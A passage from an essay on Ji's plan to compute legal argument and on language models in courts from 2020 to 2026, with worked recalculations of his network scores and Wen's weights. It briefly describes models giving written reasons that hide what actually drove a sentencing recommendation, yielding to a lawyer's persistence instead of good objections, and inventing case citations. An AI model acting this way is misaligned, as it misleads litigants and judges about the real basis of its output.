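Ji does not give the formula for combining the scores, which is the difficult part. A judge might, for example, have to decide whether to admit a document that one side produced late. Admitting it scores 9 for justice, 7 for impartiality, 3 for speed and 4 for economy. Refusing it scores 5, 7, 9 and 8. If all four values count equally, refusal scores higher, by 29 to 23. If justice counts three times as much as each of the others, admission scores higher, by 41 to 39. The result changes when justice counts more than two and a half times as much as each of the others. The judge cannot get the right weight from the arithmetic, but the losing party can see from it exactly what to dispute.

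Ji recommends that AI systems choose the option with the highest value, and he says this step should take precedence over logical inference so that debate does not go on forever. HYPO's designers did the opposite when they postponed assigning weights. Their approach is closer to Ji's own theory, in which the parties' disagreement is supposed to produce the answer. Ji adds that when people disagree about the values themselves, they have to seek a consensus or a compromise.

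He suggests several sources for the weights. One is a method by Thomas Saaty, an American expert on decision-making, in which people compare criteria two at a time and a calculation turns their comparisons into weights. The parties could at least ask whoever made the comparisons to defend them. Ji gives more space to a method that derives the weights from the connections between topics.

### The network of topics

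Ji's example has six topics, here called A to F. A link between two topics means that they have some logical or rhetorical relation. The links are A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. C has the most links, four, so it is the most "central" topic by a simple count.

A simple count treats all links alike, so Ji also uses a method by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich in which a link to a well-connected topic counts for more. The method replaces each topic's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. C's neighbours are A, B, D and E, so its new score is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. D's neighbours are C, E and F, so its new score is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Ji notes that this step must be repeated until the relative scores settle. He reports that C then drops from first place to third, behind D and E.

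A recalculation that is not Ji's own does not confirm the drop. It uses links reconstructed from his published figures, and only one network fits those figures.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one round | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| One round, largest score set to 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ji's final scores | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
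| Recalculated final scores | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ji's final scores for A, B and F are correct, but his 0.89 for C is its value after only one round. In further rounds, C and D keep changing places. Their scores start at 4 and 3, then go to 8 and 9, 26 and 23, and 62 and 67. The relative gap shrinks towards zero, and in the end C, D and E tie exactly.

Adding up the neighbours' scores confirms the tie. Once the scores have settled, another round multiplies all of them by the same number, here 1 + √3, or about 2.73. C's neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 0.37 + 0.37 and D's to 1 + 1 + 0.73. Without rounding the two sums are equal, because the score of D's neighbour F is exactly the combined score of C's two weakest neighbours. Ji is still right that the method narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores, from 0.75 to 0.63, but it removes C's lead without putting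 D and E ahead.

The slip does not affect the method, and readers can find it because Ji published his figures. A litigant could not find such a slip in a secret formula.

### From well connected to weighty

Even with correct arithmetic, the plan also assumes that a well-connected topic deserves more weight in a decision. The best argument for this assumption is coherence, since a court that disregards a topic may also have to give up the many other legal arguments that depend on it. But the lines in Ji's network do not show dependence. They have no direction and can stand for either conflict or support, so a topic that conflicts with four others scores as highly as one that supports four.

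Ji defends the approach by pointing to a study of citations in the US Supreme Court. In *Network Analysis and the Law*, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) mapped 26,681 majority opinions from 1791 to 2005 to measure how relevant each case was to the law of its time. They tested their scores by predicting later citations. A rise of one standard deviation in their main score raised the chance that the Supreme Court would cite a case in a given year by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for a plain citation count, so networks contain information that simple counting misses.

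However, a court may cite a case often because the same kind of dispute keeps coming up. Fowler and colleagues found that 19 of the 20 most relevant cases in 1955 involved the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states. By 2005 most of the top 20 concerned the First Amendment, which protects free speech. That shift is a poor reason to think a judge in 1955 should have given free speech less weight. Conversely, lawyers may rarely need to invoke the rule that nobody can be judge in his own case, because judges seldom break it, but a breach can be enough to overturn a judgment.

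The study also gives reasons for caution about Bonacich's method. Fowler and colleagues preferred another, partly because his gives no credit to cases that nobody has cited yet and so underrates recent ones. Ji's network has a similar bias, since a new argument starts with few links. This should worry Ji, who fears that software will stop courts from discovering new rights. Fowler and colleagues also used only the ranking of their scores and treated the distances between scores as arbitrary. A value function needs more than a ranking, because it multiplies by the weights. The ratios between Bonacich's scores are mathematically fixed, but nothing shows that a topic with twice the score deserves twice the weight.

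Ji would go further and count how often a principle appears in judgments, the mass media and online opinion. This conflicts with his warning, in the same article's discussion of risk regulation, that people exaggerate small but dramatic dangers and neglect larger ones. He wants expert discussion to correct them, but counting media mentions would build that exaggeration into the weights. Frequency may be a reasonable way to choose which topics a program shows a lawyer first, but it is a poor reason for a court to prefer one party's argument.

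### Work for lawyers

Ji sets limits on the plan. He calls Struck's catalogue a subjective hypothesis and admits it is incomplete and mixes different kinds of topics. He wants legal experts to supervise deep learning even if the technology improves greatly, and he asks designers of smart courts to leave enough room for interpretation and argument.

Ji supports the last demand with an old Greek puzzle. A student of rhetoric agrees to pay half the fee after winning a first case, and the teacher sues for the money. If the student wins, nothing is due under the judgment, but the money is due under the contract. If the student loses, the reverse holds. Ji connects this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The comparison is loose, since a court can settle the fee by deciding what the contract meant. But the court must go outside the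 terms that produced the contradiction, and Ji wants legal software to leave people free to do that.

Under the plan, lawyers would have the large task of organizing their background knowledge for machines. They would start with general clauses such as good faith, extract the meta-rules that govern them, and sort the topics lawyers use to argue about them. Then they would have to agree on the moves in a debate and on the weights. Much of this would be useful even without a computer, because a judge who had the five rules on estoppel to hand would find it harder to skip one. But the work would never be finished, since in Ji's theory each debate can change the rules for the next. Ji does not say who would approve the catalogue or how a litigant could challenge an entry. If the catalogue is only a hypothesis, parties need a way to dispute it in court, as they would a witness's evidence.

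## Language models, courts and lawyers, 2020–2026

Ji's 2019 verdict that AI could not take part in legal argumentation is out of date. Large language models, programs that learn to write from huge quantities of text, can argue that Yu Huan acted in self-defence and then rebut that argument from the prosecutor's side. Ji had based part of his pessimism on the frame and symbol grounding problems, but a model can now pick out the locked door as a relevant fact in Yu's case without being given a list, whether or not it understands what a door is. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026) report in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* that ChatGPT has passed the American bar exam and that a Chinese model called Faguan (法观) has passed China's national legal qualification exam.

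The models acquired this ability without the preparation Ji had asked of lawyers, because they learned how lawyers argue mostly from ordinary text. In a talk on the history of Chinese legal AI, Wu (2025), a researcher at Zhejiang University, describes early systems that used one model for each task, such as predicting a judgment or writing the "court's view", the part of a judgment that gives the reasons. Researchers later built large legal models such as Zhihai-Luwen by training a general model further, giving it examples to imitate and letting it look up documents.

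Computing legal argument therefore no longer requires Ji's catalogue, though the catalogue could still serve as a checklist. A judge could use it, for instance, to check whether a model's draft had dealt with all five of his rules on estoppel. His demand that legal experts supervise the machines remains more relevant, since someone who knows the law still has to choose the examples and check the answers.

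Ji also expected AI to help make legal argument objective and neutral, but warned that it could turn argument into a formality. The warning now seems more accurate than the expectation, because a language model will usually write a decent argument for whichever side asks. A well-written judgment is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a judge weighed the case.

### Right results and real reasons

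Suppose a model recommends three years in prison for a theft and gives the value of the goods and the defendant's criminal record as its reasons. Three years may be the right sentence, and the reasons may read well. But if the model would have recommended two years for a defendant with a local address, then the address affected the recommendation and the written reasons left it out. A defence lawyer could dispute the value of the goods but would not know to challenge the use of the address.

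Changing the address and running the model again can reveal such a hidden influence. This requires access to the model, which defence lawyers in Shanghai did not have when Wu and Lin studied the 206 system there.

Most tests of legal AI measure whether a model knows the law and applies it correctly. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests both models' knowledge of Chinese law and their use of it in reasoning, since a model may misquote a statute, or quote it correctly but misapply it. Xu and colleagues attribute unreliable citations to general training, which includes legal texts but doesn't focus on them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, models that do extra computation before answering, because it was unclear whether their success at general reasoning carried over to law.

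In *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) still considered the logical reasoning of language models insufficient for the courts. They proposed a sentencing recommendation framework that adds legal expertise to the model, which is close to what Ji recommended. However, models have improved quickly, and the mistakes of o1 and R1, which are already old, are poor evidence of what current models can do.

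Higher exam scores would not settle Ji's question, because an examiner compares an answer with a key and no losing party gets to reply. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related objection to lawyers who want to ask a language model, instead of a judge, what a contract or statute means. It argues that anybody can put words on a page, and that the proposal's supporters have no plausible account of what makes those words a legitimate interpretation. Ji's theory suggests that they become legitimate when the other side has had a fair chance to answer them. On this view, a lawyer may use a model's reading of a contract as an argument, but the reading has no extra authority because a model produced it.

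### Reasons written after the decision

Liu and Li (2024) report that at a court in Shenzhen, the judge first decides the case, a language model then writes reasons for the decision, and the judge revises them. This is the opposite of the order Ji feared, and it gives some protection against algorithmic dictatorship because the judge decides before seeing the model's text. But it also means that the model's reasons cannot have led to the decision.

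Human judges often work in this order too, as Zhou observed. But a judge who has to write the reasons sometimes finds that they do not support the decision, and may change it. A model that can write plausible reasons for either result removes this check.

Liu and Li similarly worry that the procedure may amplify judges' errors and biases by reinforcing what they already believe. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but not established. They also expect the procedure to remain in use however much the technology improves, because judges remain accountable for the result. This seems too confident, since a judge can be formally accountable and still ask the model first.

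The court could bring the procedure closer to Ji's theory by asking the model for the losing side's best argument before the judge commits to a decision, much as HYPO generated arguments for both sides. The judge would then have an objection to answer, though it would not replace the losing party's own objections.

### What the court rules protect

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the courts. As Chen and Xu explain, the opinion treats AI output only as a reference, leaves the decision to judges and makes them responsible for it. In its March 2026 work report, the court repeated that AI may only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Shenzhen's procedure seems to satisfy both documents, which suggests that the rules do more to keep judges in control of the result than to keep their reasons honest.

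Chen and Xu argue that "human in charge" should require more than a judge's signature on a machine's conclusion. The judge should understand the basis for the output, check the important facts and rules, and be able to reject it, and the parties should be able to challenge any technology that affected the decision. Chen and Xu also doubt that courts can safely automate the clerical work and leave judgment to people, because a program that ranks similar cases or summarizes evidence affects what the judge reads first.

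*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, and separates core judicial functions from court management and services to the public. Case sorting complicates this division because, while assigning hearing rooms by program requires no legal reasons, sorting cases into simple and difficult may determine how much argument a party gets.

The Supreme People's Court issued a newer opinion on 7 September 2026. According to Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, its 24 articles cover disputes about AI, such as how to assign liability when a self-driving car injures someone, rather than the courts' own use of it. Chen and Xu note that in the European Union, duties such as human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI used in courts, will not apply until December 2027.

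Chinese courts now have their own language models. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) describes Faxin, which the Supreme People's Court introduced in November 2024 as its first proprietary model. Zheng Xi's *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025) mentions a platform that the Xiangzhou District Court in Zhuhai launched in September 2024. The platform uses the first model that a Chinese court at the lowest level developed and trained itself.

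Zheng worries about the companies that usually supply such systems, because in practice they help control the procedure and take part in judging. A court with its own model has less excuse for keeping it secret than one whose supplier claims a trade secret, but the parties can still examine the model only if the court decides to let them.

### Calculation and argument

*Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* (Lei, 2025) gives a more basic reason for keeping the decision with judges. Legal methodology is the study of how lawyers establish facts, interpret rules and fill gaps in the law. Lei argues that judging means giving reasons, and that the calculations judicial AI uses to predict from statistical patterns in past judgments are not arguments. This agrees with Ji's distinction between reasons and causes.

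The reasons a model writes can still be good. If a model correctly identifies that a contract's deadline fell on a public holiday, the point is as good as it would be from a lawyer. Lei also argues that machines cannot properly reconstruct the facts from evidence or replace creative interpretation. Like Ji's claims of 2019, that claim about machines' abilities may not remain true. The argument that a court owes people reasons does not depend on that claim.

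Like Ji's plan, Wen Rong's proposal in *法律解释的算法驱动及其应用规范* (2025) involves a lot of calculation. Wen regards interpretation as a form of argument, and proposes weighing each interpretive argument by multiplying three numbers: the importance of the method, the strength of the evidence, and the validity of the algorithm that processed the evidence. Wen's example is whether "close relative" includes a cousin. Arguments from the wording and the rest of the legal system support one answer, and arguments from the law's purpose and social values support the other.

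| Argument from | Method | Evidence | Validity | Weight | Deduction for conflict | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Legal system | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Purpose | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Values | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2 | 5.2 |

The answer based on wording and system at first wins by 15.3 to 14.4. Wen then adapts an idea of Robert Alexy's and subtracts points from each argument according to how far its conclusion departs from the others. After these deductions, the same answer loses by 7.3 to 10.4. The deductions are meant to stop a literal reading from winning when it does great damage to the law's purpose.

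The result is fragile. If the validity of the algorithm for wording were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the literal answer would lose even before the deductions, by 13.8 to 14.4. The reversal also depends on unequal deductions. Wen subtracts three points from the argument from wording for its conflict with purpose and three more for its conflict with values, but only one point each from purpose and values for their conflict with wording. If each of these deductions were one point, the literal answer would win by 11.3 to 10.4.

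Wen accepts that arbitrary numbers would defeat the purpose, and suggests taking the weights from expert ratings or from a statistical analysis of past judgments. The second method has the same problem as Zichuan's sentencing tariff, because it treats what judges did as what they ought to do. The main benefit, as with Ji's value function, may be that a litigant can see which number to challenge.

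Wen is more cautious than Ji, who wanted the highest score to take precedence over logical inference. Wen would use algorithms only in hard cases that ordinary methods cannot resolve, and would have the court explain the data and the calculation in the judgment or an annex. A judge could reject the algorithm's answer after giving reasons. Wen also objects to using an algorithm merely to decorate an argument, which is a useful rule for courts that ask a language model to write up decisions they have already made.

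### Learning from society

Wen criticizes Ji's network of topics for taking its weights only from inside the legal system, when legal values concern the whole of society. This criticism is only partly fair, because Ji also proposed counting how often principles appear in the media and online. Wen would use surveys and experiments, and cites research in which most people judged what is "reasonable" more by how common it is than by its costs and benefits. Surveys have an advantage over media counts because a party can object to a leading question in a survey, but can do little about the number of newspaper articles on a subject.

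Yu Chengfeng (2024), in *法律人工智能新范式*, gives a reason to distrust both rule-based and data-driven methods. Yu draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue that a legal system has to learn from society while deciding by its own rules what counts as a legal reason. Rule-based programs follow the rules but cannot learn from new cases. Data-driven systems, which for Yu include language models, learn from outside but have no firm rules to filter what they learn. If a court took its weights straight from public opinion, the law would lose its independence.

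Yu gives the hypothetical example of a personal speed limit. The law sets one limit for everyone because it could never measure each driver's skill, but with enough data it could set a different limit for each driver. That might prevent accidents, but it would make legal argument harder, because a driver could no longer point to someone else who drove at the same speed and went unpunished.

Yu argues that combining the two kinds of program is not enough, because nobody has resolved the conflict between their principles. Yu proposes three types of legal AI. The first applies settled rules to easy cases, and the second pursues policy goals such as reducing risk. The third limits the second and provides procedures for rebuttal, dissent and challenge.

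This resembles Ji's contrast between the complete world of interpretation and the unbounded environment of argumentation, and both theorists want to protect dissent. But Yu thinks courts hold the law together by connecting each decision with earlier ones, while Ji thinks this requires agreement among the people who argue. Yu's view better explains why a court should sometimes ignore a popular opinion, though Ji's offers more to a litigant who thinks the earlier decisions were wrong.

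Part of Yu's technical argument is out of date. Yu says a trained system has to start again from zero when it is given a new legal problem, but developers can train a model like Zhihai-Luwen further, and it can look up a new statute. Yu's legal point still holds, because a model that finds a new rule has no authority to decide whether a court should adopt it.

### If the reasoning were perfect

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by a machine could be legitimate even if its reasoning matched human reasoning perfectly. Avery calls transparency, accuracy and accountability "easy" problems by comparison, because we can at least imagine solving them. Avery considers three arguments that the hard problem is real: law is essentially deliberative, it depends on first-person moral judgment, and people grant it less authority when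 a machine writes it.

Ji's strict test seems to make the problem easier than Avery thinks, because a machine's judgment would pass if everyone accepted it after a fair debate. The evidence that people respect machine-made law less therefore matters a great deal to Ji's argument. But attitudes can change, so that evidence doesn't give him a permanent objection to machine judges.

The argument from deliberation is harder for him to dismiss. The parties can still debate in front of a machine, but a fair debate also needs someone who will change the decision if an objection is good. A model may change its answer because a lawyer's objection is good or because the lawyer kept pressing, and its written reply may look the same in both cases. Human judges can also yield to pressure rather than reasons, but they are accountable for their decisions.

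In *加速主義*, an essay from a Hong Kong forum on regulating AI, Ji (2026) returns to the dispute over what machines can do. He contrasts two traditions. The humanist tradition, represented by Descartes and the tacit-knowledge theorist Michael Polanyi, holds that no computer can program intuition, feeling and experience. The other is represented by Leibniz, who thought everything was computable. Ji's own work draws on both, since he defended tacit knowledge against the smart courts but also planned to compute value judgments.

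In *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, Ji (2026) discusses AI agents, which choose and use tools to complete a task instead of only answering questions. He regards them as acting subjects rather than passive tools, and argues that several agents working together can have effects that nobody can predict or reduce to what each agent did. He wants special legislation for agents and is not writing about courts. But if several agents prepared a judgment, even one signed by a judge, there might be no single line of reasoning to show the losing party.

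No published revision of the 2019 plan has been found, nor has any statement by Ji on language models in courts or law teaching. He may have made one in his recent books. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT* (2024), which he edited, and *Procedure and Argumentation* (2025). He also chairs the China Computer Federation's association for computational law, so he is evidently still interested in the subject.

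### Lawyers' work and training

Lawyers have adopted the tools quickly. Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) reports a LexisNexis survey of 404 legal professionals in mainland China, 88% of whom used AI, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. The share was 93% among lawyers and trainees, and 86% among company counsel, compliance officers and risk managers. Common uses included memos and summaries of case files, but using AI can mean anything from polishing an email to drafting a contract. LexisNexis also has an interest in high numbers because it sells legal research and AI products.

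Junior lawyers traditionally learned from this kind of work. Runyon (2026) writes in *Law schools are making bold moves around AI* that AI is dismantling it, and urges law schools to redesign their courses. The publisher, Thomson Reuters, is another seller of legal software. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Education Pushes Skills, Clinics, and Healthy Skepticism* (2026) doubts predictions that AI will replace junior lawyers and reports that schools are already adapting. Both articles are about American law schools. There is better evidence on how many lawyers use AI than on what has happened to junior lawyers.

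The loss of routine work could matter even if all junior lawyers keep their jobs. Summarizing a long file teaches a trainee which facts are worth arguing about, and someone who has never done it may not notice what a model's summary has left out. Chen and Xu recommend that law schools teach students to analyse evidence and to verify and correct AI answers, because passing an exam does not show that someone can weigh interests or explain a decision. In an exercise in the spirit of Ji's theory, students would draft the losing party's appeal against a judgment written by a model.

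Lawyers also have to make sure that the opposing side can answer their arguments. In June 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing side could not distinguish those cases or argue that they were wrongly decided, because they did not exist.

Because a model may be able to draft every argument in a case, Ji's reason for reserving work for people now has to be that only certain people are entitled to do it, rather than that machines cannot. A lawyer needs the client's authority to concede a point, because the concession frees the other side from having to prove it. When two values conflict, the judge has to choose which takes priority, explain the choice to the person who loses by it, and remain open to changing it. People also have to be able to dispute the system, including its data and weights.

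Language models may make the theory fairer to litigants who have no lawyer and cannot put a grievance into legal language. A tenant facing eviction can now ask a model to turn a complaint into a legal objection, which the court then has to answer.
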